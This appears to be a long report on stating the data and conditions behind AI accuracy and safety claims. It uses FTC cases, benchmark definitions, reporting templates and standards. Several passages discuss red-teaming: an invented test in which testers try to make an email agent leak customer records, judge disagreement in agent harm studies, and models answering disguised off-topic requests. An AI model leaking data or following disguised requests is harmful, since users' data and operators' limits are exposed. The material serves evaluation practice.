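The complaint says that the model identified 53.2% of the AI-written texts in the non-academic test. The FTC's press release on the proposed settlement said that "the accuracy rate on general-purpose content was just 53 percent", and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% covers only AI-written texts. The complaint defines accuracy as correct classifications divided by all classifications, and by that definition the best figure for non-academic text is 74.5%.

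The two figures describe quite different tools. Suppose that both come from the same test, and that people wrote half of the texts. To be right 74.5% of the time overall, the detector must have been right about 95.8% of the human-written texts. A coin toss would wrongly flag half of them, and this detector would flag about 4%. Its accuracy then depends on how many of the submitted texts an AI wrote:

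| Share of texts written by AI | Accuracy | Share of flagged texts that AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 58% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 93% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 100% |

The comparison with a coin toss is fair for a customer in the last row. The complaint concerns such a customer, a marketer who submits only AI-written copy to find out whether anyone would detect it. The press release omits the condition that all the text is AI-written. For a teacher whose students write 90% of their essays themselves, the detector would be far better than a coin toss, but about four in ten of the essays it flagged would be the students' own work.

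None of these figures supports the advertisement, so the error in the press release doesn't weaken the FTC's case. In August 2025 the FTC voted 3–0 to approve a final order that bars Workado from claiming its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. Still, the episode shows that people can leave a condition out of a summary even when they are correcting someone else for the same mistake.

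### "Zero gender or racial bias"

In December 2024 the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, whose facial recognition software was used in products such as a home security system. According to the complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company promised on its website "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support the promise. NIST had tested the company's algorithms several times between 2019 and 2023 and published results showing error rates that differed by sex and region of birth.

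Workado applied a real score to the wrong kind of text, while IntelliVision used a description of its training data in place of a score. Varied training data may well reduce bias, but someone has to measure the errors for each group to know whether it did. If a security system confuses two people from one group more often than two people from another, it gives the first group weaker protection against intruders.

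The "millions of faces" in IntelliVision's training data also came from only about 100,000 people. The company used software to make several variants of each picture. Counting the pictures overstates their variety, just as counting test prompts does when many of them reword the same request.

No finite test could have supported the word "zero". A test can show that the difference between two groups is probably smaller than some amount, for the groups and conditions tested. The same limit applies to IntelliVision's claim that a photo or video image could not fool its software. Even if 300 independent photos had all failed to fool it, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar photos would have been about 1%. The FTC later finalized its order against the company.

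### "Certified" and "guaranteed"

People can read a term too broadly even when those who chose it define it precisely. A robustness certificate covers only one input and others close to it, but in everyday use, certification applies to a whole person or machine, such as an electrician or a lift.

Cullen and colleagues argue that the words "certified" and "guaranteed" imply an absolute improvement in security. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protection, and an attacker could exploit the gap between what the company expects and what the certificate covers. The researchers call the likely result "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but add little protection. They cite a precedent in differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published data reveal about individuals, where a formal guarantee can turn into advertising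 material.

They also consider the objection that even an incomplete certificate improves security. They accept that it can, but expect false confidence to lead users to neglect other measures. They offer no survey or incident showing that users behave this way. They also write that certification research has remained far from practical use, so there may be few customers to mislead yet. Their argument is best read as a warning about what could happen when vendors start to sell certified systems. They recommend studying how the wording affects users' expectations, as privacy researchers have begun to do.

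### What a 59% hallucination rate counts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, it reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Many readers would take the first figure to mean that 59% of Astra's answers are false. The company's benchmark page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate differently:

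hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Questions that the model answers correctly don't appear in the formula at all. To find how many of all the questions it gets wrong, a reader also needs its accuracy, the share it answers correctly:

share of all questions answered incorrectly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The November article gives no accuracy figure for Astra. The best scores on the benchmark page, all for other models, are 66% to 68%. If Astra's accuracy were 65%, it would answer 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 350, it would get 59%, or about 207, wrong, and it would decline or only partially answer the rest. It would then be wrong on about 21% of all questions, and about 24% of its answers would be wrong, leaving out the partial ones.

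Sometimes a reader can recover the missing accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. If n is the net score and h the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then

accuracy = (n + h) ÷ (1 + h)

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy is therefore about 59%, and it gets about 5% of all questions wrong.

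*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in an AI newsletter, wrongly defined the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot both be shares of the same total. Under the correct definition, these figures mean Gemini got about 40% of all questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, with 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate, got about 33% wrong. The models' hallucination rates differ by 30 points, but the shares of all questions they got wrong differ by only about seven.

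There are good reasons to measure the rate this way. Suppose Artificial Analysis removed 200 of the questions that Astra got right in the example. Its accuracy would fall from 65% to 56%, and its share of wrong answers would rise from 21% to 26%, but its hallucination rate would stay at 59%. The rate therefore depends less on how many easy questions a benchmark contains. (When the company did remove questions that had become too easy, it told readers that the lower net scores came from the change of dataset and not from worse models.)

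The word "hallucination" causes part of the confusion. Artificial Analysis adds to it by saying the rate measures a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. The test records only that an answer was wrong, so a false fact that the model has learned and repeats counts the same as a guess.

### How readers take unqualified claims

Linguists use the term "generic" for a sentence, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", that describes a whole category without saying how many members it covers. "This model refuses harmful requests" has the same form. Earlier studies, mostly of undergraduates, found that readers took generics to cover nearly all members of a category and rated them as more widely applicable than past-tense claims.

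Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in medicine or psychology, interpreted 18 one-sentence findings from those two fields. Each finding appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or hedged with words such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

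Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest, but they came from changing only a few words. Laypeople also read the generics as applying more widely than most scientists did, so a scientist who writes one may not realize how broadly readers will interpret it.

In the study by Peters and colleagues, hedging made a finding slightly less credible, by 0.14 points, while the past tense made it very slightly more credible, by 0.05. A developer who worries that qualifications will sound weak could therefore report the result in the past tense and include the size of the test, as in "The model refused 515 of 520 harmful requests." The study did not include claims about AI or claims with percentages, so applying its results to a sentence like this is an extrapolation.

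They also asked two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the same questions, and both rated generics as even more widely applicable than laypeople did. Earlier studies found that language models often replace qualified claims with generics when they summarize scientific texts. If a manager asks a chatbot to summarize a long system card, the summary could therefore omit conditions that the developer stated in full.

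### Matching the claim to the test

Salaudeen and colleagues offer a method for checking whether a test supports a claim. They separate the measurement, such as "15 of 20 questions correct", from the evaluation, which interprets it, and from the claim based on it. They then ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which testers can observe directly, or a construct, an abstract quality that they can only measure indirectly. For example, accuracy on the exercises in an algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning, safety and trustworthiness are constructs.

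The method borrows five kinds of validity from psychological testing. Workado's claim to be 98.3% accurate on customers' text does badly on most of them:

| Kind of validity | Question | Workado's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | No. The score came from academic text alone. |
| Criterion | Does the score agree with a trusted measure? | Unknown. Workado never checked it against text like its customers'. |
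| Construct | Does the test measure the intended concept? | Largely yes. Whether an AI wrote a text is a matter of fact. |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | No. The best accuracy on non-academic text was 74.5%. |
| Consequential | Does the evaluation consider the effects of using the score? | No. One figure combines missed AI text with false accusations. |

External validity is close to what the linking assumption requires, because both concern whether a result carries over from the test to another setting.

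When a result fails some of these checks, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for a narrower claim that it does support rather than discarding it. The students' 98.3% is good evidence about research abstracts written by people or by ChatGPT, and a journal editor could have used it. Salaudeen and colleagues also say that no checklist can settle validity conclusively, so two careful readers may still disagree about how broad a claim a test supports.

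Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centered AI, reduces the method to asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Anyone with access to the students' published results could have answered all three questions about Workado in a few minutes.

### Company reports on dangerous abilities

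AI companies also test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. If a model scores low, the company claims that it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies published scores and a conclusion but usually didn't explain how one led to the other.

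OpenAI concluded that its model o3 could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats but was close to being able to. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic listed thresholds for many tests of Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision was based on.

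These reports omit the link between a score and a danger. Even a reader who knows every question in the test cannot judge the claim without knowing which result would have counted against it.

Stein-Perlman also argues that companies often fail to bring out a model's full ability. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He thinks Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but that its evidence didn't support this conclusion. When DeepMind recalculated its score on a test of AI research skills to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. He says he cherry-picked his examples of poor testing because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, so the examples show that large errors happen but not how common they are.

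Some of this has since changed. Companies had started to call their safeguards "load-bearing" by August 2025, according to the title of a post on the same forum, meaning that the safety claim now depends on them. Such a company needs to show that its safeguards hold, rather than that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so its claim depends on who attacked the safeguards and how. OpenAI also plotted GPT-6 Astra's results against the number of attack attempts, which addresses a complaint much like Stein-Perlman's about single attempts, though in a different kind of test. It is less clear whether companies now explain which scores would change their minds.

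### Specialists and short summaries

Researchers and companies can reasonably reply to much of this that specialists know the limits of a certificate or a benchmark score, and that a summary listing every condition would be too long to read.

The Workado case supports the first half of the reply but shows that it doesn't help much. The students knew their model's limits, named it accordingly and published the unfavourable results, but customers saw only Workado's website. Cullen and colleagues answer the same objection about certificates by pointing out that people without technical training will also read the claims and may overestimate them.

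Specialists also sometimes generalize beyond limits they know about. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, a systematic review, found that researchers made generalized claims in more than 52% of articles despite having reported limits on how far their results applied. The review found at most a weak link between broad claims and citations, and it suggests that scientists may generalize without meaning to, though a desire for attention may explain some of these claims.

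The argument about length is weaker still, because the missing condition is often only a few words long. "98.3% accurate on academic text" is three words longer than the advertised version. The FTC could have used fewer words by writing "caught 53% of AI-written text". Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* took a paragraph to explain that the model's 91% score on the hallucination test was not the share of its answers that were wrong, but TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* put the condition in its headline with the words "when it doesn't know, it makes stuff up anyway".

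The reply is more convincing for a claim with many conditions. The full form of a pass rate has five parts besides the result, too many for a headline. A writer can still keep the condition that would most change the reader's decision. For Workado's customers, that was the kind of text. For the marketer in the FTC's complaint, it was that an AI had written all of the text. A claim about certification needs to state at least the size of the change covered and the share of test inputs certified, as in "certified against small pixel changes on 49% of test photographs".

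### Evidence about decision makers

Much less is known about the last of the five steps. Peters and colleagues measured how people interpret a sentence, but did not ask them to buy, approve or regulate anything. The Workado complaint does not include how many customers subscribed because of the 98.3% figure, or what they did with the tool's results. Cullen and colleagues predict that users will rely too heavily on certificates, but have not observed any who did.

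People who follow the subject closely disagree about whether test results influence decisions. According to Stanford HAI, questionable readings of benchmarks already affect high-stakes choices about regulation, funding and deployment, though the brief's summary gives no example. Stein-Perlman, in a comment under his review, doubts that the results of dangerous-capability tests change companies' decisions about training and release very much. Both could be right, because a government office with no other information may rely heavily on a published score, while a developer with internal data and a release date may not.

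Researchers could test part of this with a fairly simple experiment. They could show procurement staff a test result described as either "98.3% accurate" or "98.3% accurate on academic text" and ask whether they would buy the product to check marketing copy. Some participants should also see the 74.5% score on non-academic text, to test whether naming the dataset is enough or whether buyers need a result from data like their own.

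## What should a safety claim state about its data?

Adding "on academic text" to Workado's advertisement would not have told a marketer whether to subscribe. The marketer also needed a result for marketing copy, or an admission that nobody had tested any. A claim should give readers enough information to work out what the result means for their own use. Besides naming the system and the test procedure, that takes 11 fields:

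| Field | What to state | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Version, source and rule for choosing items | Readers can't tell whether the items were easy, or came from an older model's failures |
| Population | The wider collection that the items represent | Readers apply the result to whatever inputs they have in mind |
| Counts | Items and failures, in the same unit | A rate per prompt passes for a rate per reply |
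| Grouping | How many independent families the items form | 520 prompts may carry as much information as 28 |
| Judge | Who or what judged, by which criteria, with what error rates | A lenient judge makes a system look safe |
| Attempts | Tries per item, and how they combine into one outcome | The best of 392 tries looks like one strong attack |
| Bound | The highest plausible failure rate, or the lowest plausible certified accuracy | No failures in 50 looks the same as no failures in 5,000 |
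| Subgroups | Counts for each main group, and the worst group | A good average hides a language or topic that often fails |
| Linking assumption | Why the result should hold in use, and the evidence | A clean test on unusual inputs passes for a safe deployment |
| Omissions | Known kinds of input that nobody tested | Readers assume that the system passed on them |
| Expiry | The test date, and the events that end the claim | People keep quoting a result for a system that has since changed |

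A safety claim should describe the judge as well as name it, because a different judge can change both the scores and the ranking of systems. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often adopt success criteria from an earlier dataset or judge without stating them.

*X-AgentRed* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle personal services, shows how far two modern judges can differ. When the target was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 found harm in 46.0% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 found it in 23.6%. The harm rate was 19.6% if both judges had to agree and 50.0% if either verdict was enough. Opus 5 was the stricter judge for three of the four targets, all except Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from the same company as Opus 5. Four targets are too few to show favouritism, but Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models rate their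 own output more favourably. They recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system it scores.

The linking assumption is most useful when it states a number that someone can check. For example, a developer can check whether "at most 25% of messages are in Spanish" still holds and make the safety claim expire when it doesn't, whereas "the test reflects real use" is too vague to be proven false.

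### Kaur's reporting template

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for red-team null results, to be filled in once for each model and kind of harm. The fields differ greatly in what they demand of testers:

| Fields in the template | What testers need |
|---|---|
| Harm category, procedure, unit of one trial, number of trials, number of failures, replies per prompt, exact upper bound | Test records |
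| Similarity within families (ρ), effective sample size, bound adjusted for families | Some failures to estimate ρ from, or an assumed maximum |
| Smallest difference worth detecting, chance of detecting it | A decision before the test |
| Evidence threshold, strongest claim supported, whether the harm is too rare to test for | Judgements about costs, prior odds and the likely harm rate |
| How often the procedure finds faults in faulty and in acceptable systems, and two measures of evidence based on those rates | Reference systems of both kinds, if the testers adapt their attacks |
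| Distance from deployment inputs, consistency across rewordings, success of unfamiliar attacks | Samples of real use and real attacks, and further tests |

Any evaluator can complete the seven fields in the top row with data the laboratory already holds when it runs the evaluation. Kaur writes that this covers all the necessary data, but it doesn't cover the last two rows, and Kaur concedes in the paper's list of limitations that testers must estimate both fault-finding rates. Evaluators who have no reference system should write "not measured", because a guessed rate would make the figure for the strength of the evidence look more exact than it is.

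The field for the strongest supported claim is practical and worth copying. A developer whose model passes 520 independent prompts can claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards safety if the harm rate in question is about 1%. If that rate is about one in 10,000, Kaur would allow the developer to claim only an upper bound of one in 174 on the harm rate.

The template has no field for the judge or scoring rule, although Kaur stresses that the harm rate depends on it. It also lacks fields for the version of the prompts and the claim's expiry. Its formula for effective sample size defines m as the number of replies per prompt, but m should be the number of prompts in a family, as in the paper's derivation. A developer who collects one reply to each of 520 prompts, in families of 25, would enter m = 1 and get an effective sample size of 520. With ρ at 0.1, the correct size is about 153.

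### A certified-accuracy claim, rewritten

The figures in this example and the next two are invented, and all bounds have 95% confidence. The original claim is "Our road-sign classifier is certified robust at radius 0.5." In full, it might read:

> Version 3 of the classifier labelled 1,280 of 2,000 dashboard photographs (64%) correctly and was certified on them against any ℓ2 pixel change of up to 0.5. The share for similar photographs is at least 62%. Testers chose one photograph at random from each of 2,000 drives in the maker's 2025 road survey. The results were 1,120 of 1,600 in dry daylight (70%), 135 of 300 in rain (45%) and 25 of 100 at night (25%). Each certificate used 100,000 noisy copies of the photograph and has at most a 0.1% chance of error. Two people labelled every photograph, and a third person checked 200 labels and found one wrong. The 64% applies to vehicles that meet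 a similar mix of light and weather, as 400 customer vehicles did in 2025. Nobody tested fog, snow or signs with stickers. The claim expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the maker changes the classifier or camera.

A safety claim written for an executive could read, "The classifier was correct and provably unaffected by tiny pixel changes on 64% of 2,000 dashboard photographs, but on only 25% of those taken at night."

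Suppose a courier company needs the classifier to reach 60%. Its vans drive at night 60% of the time and in dry daylight the rest, so it should expect 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 70% = 43%. The company would have no reason to reject the classifier based on the original claim, but even the one-sentence version would lead it to ask about night driving.

### A pass rate, rewritten

The original claim is "Our pharmacy assistant gives 99% safe responses."

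> On 9 March 2026, version 5 of the assistant, with its production instructions, gave acceptable replies to 1,188 of 1,200 questions about medicines (99%). Testers made the questions by drawing 300 messages at random from those that customers sent in January and wording each in four ways. A language model judged one reply per question against pharmacists' written rules. The 12 failures came from six of the 300 messages, so the rate of failures that this judge would flag is at most 3.9%. In English, 2 of 960 replies failed (0.2%, at most 2.0%). In Spanish, 10 of 240 failed (4.2%, at most 17%). Pharmacists confirmed all 12 failures and found none in a random 300 of the other replies, so the judge missed at most 10. The 99% figure applies only if customers keep asking similar questions, about 20% of them in Spanish, as they did throughout 2025. Nobody tested other languages, long conversations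 or deliberate misuse. The claim no longer applies if the model or its instructions change, or if Spanish messages exceed 25%.

This version accounts for related prompts without estimating ρ. The share of messages with at least one failed wording can't be lower than the share of failed replies, so an exact upper bound on the message failure rate is also a safe, though cautious, bound on the reply failure rate.

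A safety claim written for an executive could say, "In March 2026 the assistant answered 99% of 1,200 medicine questions acceptably, but only 96% of those in Spanish, and nobody tested deliberate misuse."

Suppose the pharmacy's rule is to launch only where the expected pass rate is at least 98.5%. In a region where 40% of messages are in Spanish, the expected rate is about 98.2%, so the pharmacy might launch in English only and send Spanish messages to staff.

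### A red-team null result, rewritten

The original claim is "Our red team found no way to make the email agent leak customer data."

> In June 2026, 12 testers from two security firms worked separately for 40 hours each, trying to get version 2 of the agent to send customer records to an outside address. Each made 800 attempts, and none succeeded. Each tester counts as one trial, so a similar tester with the same time has at most a 22% chance of success. Six testers attacked through the text of emails and six through attachments, and the bound for each route alone is 39%. An attempt counted as a success if a record reached the outside address, and the mail log caught all 100 transfers in a test run. Ten other testers spent 40 hours each on a copy of the agent with a planted weakness, and six found it. The result applies to attackers with similar skill, time and access, and the only evidence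 that real attackers are similar is the firms' experience of investigating them. Nobody tested calendar invitations or languages other than English. The claim lapses if the agent gains new tools, if its model changes, or if someone publishes a successful attack on a similar agent.

For an executive, the claim could read, "Twelve skilled testers each spent 40 hours trying to make the agent leak customer records by email, and none succeeded, but a similar attacker could still have up to a 22% chance of succeeding."

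Treating the 9,600 attempts as independent would have given a bound of 0.03%, hundreds of times lower. The planted weakness makes the null result more informative. If each tester had a 60% chance of finding a weakness, all 12 would miss it about once in 60,000 campaigns. But if each had a 5% chance, all 12 would miss it 54% of the time, and at least one of 100 equally capable attackers would almost certainly find it. On this evidence, a company might reasonably use the agent for internal mail but require a person to approve outgoing messages once strangers can write to it.

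### Roads and weather as part of the claim

Engineers who build automated vehicles already tie safety claims to stated conditions, which they call the operational design domain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this domain as the operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. These can include weather, time of day, traffic and types of road. According to the University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a developer has to show that the vehicle drives safely within the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and responds by reaching a safe state, such as stopping or handing control to a driver.

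California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, updated in April 2026, requires most manufacturers to drive 50,000 autonomous test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain" before deployment. They must also certify that the vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain. A manufacturer that applies to change the permitted operating conditions needs an updated safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence, and usually another 25,000 test miles. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a safety claim that states when it expires and which tests would renew it.

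California's rules for heavy trucks contain an explicit linking assumption. Makers must complete 500,000 test miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one. For each requirement, at least 100,000 miles must be driven in California, and the rest may be driven in other states if conditions there are the "same or comparable". The California miles let the regulator check whether results from other states carry over.

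Like a pass rate, a mileage requirement provides limited evidence of safety. Even 50,000 crash-free miles would only support a claim of at most about one crash per 16,700 miles, and the total doesn't show how many of those miles were at night or in rain. Monitoring after deployment can fill some of this gap. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft United Nations regulation, says makers would have to describe the geography, roads, weather, lighting and traffic of their vehicles' operating domain, then monitor the vehicles in service. Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN forum adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026.

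### Patients as part of the claim

Medical device labelling states which patients a claim applies to. In the United States, a device's "indications for use" describe the condition it addresses and the patients it is for. The same reasoning applies to drug trials. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that calling a treatment superior means generalizing from the trial's participants to a wider patient population.

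*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that may miss cancers in patients who are not white because its training data under-represents some groups. If the classifier's label names the skin types in the study, a clinic can see which of its patients the evidence covers. But the label doesn't prevent a doctor from using the device on other patients. California's rule, by contrast, also requires that a vehicle be unable to drive itself outside its domain.

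### When the model has no fixed use

Khlaaf argues that evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model is "intractable" without an operational design domain, because the model has too many possible applications. She recommends assessing risk separately for each intended use, and points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles. The international standard for describing driving domains applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves under restricted conditions, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, and treats the domain of a vehicle that can drive anywhere as unlimited. A chatbot that a company offers for any purpose also has an unlimited domain, which no test can sample.

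The practice of naming the conditions, testing across them and retesting when they change transfers to AI. It works best if the model's developer and the company deploying the model divide the work. The developer can't know that 40% of a pharmacy's messages will be in Spanish, but can publish failure rates by language and kind of request. The pharmacy can then weight those rates by its own mix of messages and test whatever the developer left out.

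Keeping a model inside its domain is much harder. Rain and speed can be measured, but telling a medicine question from a disguised request for something else depends on meaning. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave 20 openly available models instructions for 21 narrow jobs and then tested them with off-topic questions. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plain off-topic questions and 71% of those that another model had reworded to look relevant. Adding reminders to the prompt helped considerably, raising one Llama model's overall score by 41%. The questions were mostly harmless, and newer models may do better. But a developer who claims that an assistant is safe "for pharmacy use" should report how often it responds to requests outside that use, because the pharmacy test results do not apply to those responses.

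*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the domain from operating data, which could help where nobody can list the conditions in advance. Ordinary use can still drift. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), which applies operational design domains to AI agents, identifies keeping guarantees valid when conditions move away from those at certification as an open problem. Attackers add a further difficulty because, unlike weather, they deliberately look for the edge of the domain.

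### One figure, a range or the worst case

Even a full claim usually leads with one number. Lei and colleagues combined each model's acceptance of legitimate questions and refusal of off-topic ones into a single score out of 100, and reported it in three languages:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 79.96 | 80.91 | 65.37 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 77.77 | 81.54 | 88.16 |

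Mistral leads on the English score, but Qwen leads on the average of the three languages, 82.5 to 75.4, and on the lowest score, 77.77 to 65.37. Mistral's low score in Hindi came from refusing about half of the legitimate questions, but it refused a larger share of off-topic questions than Qwen in all three languages. A bank that mainly feared off-topic replies might therefore still choose Mistral for Hindi speakers. A safety claim that gives a combined score, whether an average or a minimum, should also give the score's components.

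A single figure is the easiest to compare and to set a threshold for. It is also the right basis for estimating how many users will receive a harmful reply, provided the mix of prompts in the test matches the mix the reader's own users send.

A range of failure rates across several reference sets doesn't depend on how common each kind of input is. If the rates on the tested kinds run from 0.2% to 4.2%, the failure rate on any mixture of those kinds will also fall within that range, as long as the rate for each kind stays the same. The rate on an untested kind could still fall outside it. One drawback is that adding a reference set can widen the range but never narrow it, so a developer who tested ten languages may look less reliable than one who tested two.

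The worst case is the natural figure to report when attackers can choose their inputs, or when an average would hide serious harm to a small group. It is also the figure that chance distorts most. If a suite has 20 subgroups of 50 items each, and the true failure rate is 2% in all of them, there is about an 80% chance that at least one subgroup will show a rate of 6% or more. To prevent a false alarm, testers can retest the worst subgroup on new items before they publish its rate. They should also settle the list of subgroups before the test, so that a developer can't improve the worst case by leaving out the hardest group.

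A short safety claim about ordinary use is most informative when it gives the average result for a stated mix of data and the result for the worst subgroup, as in the pharmacy's "99%, but only 96% in Spanish". A claim about deliberate attacks should first report the result for the strongest attack tested, because an attacker who finds one that works has no reason to use the others.

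## Which rules already require this, and are they followed?

Most of the 11 fields recommended above appear in at least one existing standard, law or official guide. But following most of these documents is voluntary, and audits of published reports show that AI developers often leave out basic details.

### Cards and checklists

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that developers would publish with a trained model. Developers use the card to state what the model is for, which datasets they tested it on and why, and how the results differ between groups of people or conditions. A card therefore covers the reference set, the subgroups and part of the linking assumption. The original examples were a smile detector and a program that scores comments for toxicity, so the proposal didn't need rules for repeated attacks or for judging a chatbot's replies.

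*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more specific standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives. A developer who follows it reports the number of test items, an example item with a response, the scoring method, the exact model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty. If a language model did the grading, the developer reports whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other models. The developer also states which results would have shown the conclusion to be wrong, a detail that Stein-Perlman found missing from company reports.

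*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of a test. An audit card records who the evaluators were, who paid them, what access, time and computing power they had, and who checked their work. It also lists the assumptions that connect the test to real-world outcomes and the changes that would make the result obsolete, such as further training. These last two items correspond to the linking assumption and the expiry.

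*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results and adds what is known about each model and benchmark. This is meant to spare developers another form to fill in. The software also traces each score to the part of the benchmark that produced it. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on one subset of MATH-500, as recorded by Artificial Analysis. A reader who sees only the quoted claim could easily think it covers the whole MATH benchmark.

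### Government guidance

NIST's draft guide AI 800-2, released in January 2026 and open for comment until 31 March, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators account for variation between test items and between repeated replies (NIST's separate report AI 800-3 covers the statistics), consider publishing results for each item, and qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers want NIST to recommend reporting the severity of failures too, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. They also want evaluators to report whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time,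 because engineers can fix or avoid a known set of failing tasks much more easily than a set that changes from run to run.

Canada's guidance for evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, gives more detailed advice on describing a dataset. It comes from ISED, the federal innovation department, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. ISED recommends that evaluators state whether the data are public, which tasks and languages they include, when they were created, and whether any correct answers change with time or place. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy on similar questions is 74% to 89%.

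### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Its strictest rules for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, give results for particular groups of people and information about the test data. Article 10 comes close to requiring providers to justify the linking assumption, because the test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose and must take account of the setting in which people will use it.

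These articles do not set a minimum number of test items or require a margin of error. Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool declares an accuracy of 94%. The 95% margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points if the maker tested the tool on 200 applications and about 0.3 points if it used 20,000, but the declared figure is 94% either way.

The Act also relies on benchmarks whose own data may be poorly documented. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre, notes that benchmarks are expected to inform the Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness. The paper reviewed about 110 critical studies and found evidence that it is often hard to trace how, when and by whom a benchmark dataset was made. One of those studies reported that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other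 domains.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amended text gives the dates in force.

Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025. For the most capable models, signatories agree to run tests whose results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and to send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders can't easily check how well signatories describe their test data. Meta declined to sign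 the code, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

### A standard for robustness proofs

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, guides engineers in selecting and applying formal methods (mathematical proof) to assess the robustness of neural networks. A proof covers only the inputs specified in it, so a buyer also needs a certified accuracy measured on data like their own.

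The instruments differ in who has to follow them and in what they leave out:

| Instrument | Who must follow it | Main gap for a reader of safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Nobody | No rules for repeated attacks or for judging open-ended replies |
| STREAM | Nobody | No checklist entry for how testers chose the items, and no coverage of red-teaming |
| Audit cards | Nobody | Refers evaluators to other guides for the details of each test method |
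| Evaluation Cards | Nobody | Can't recover details that nobody published |
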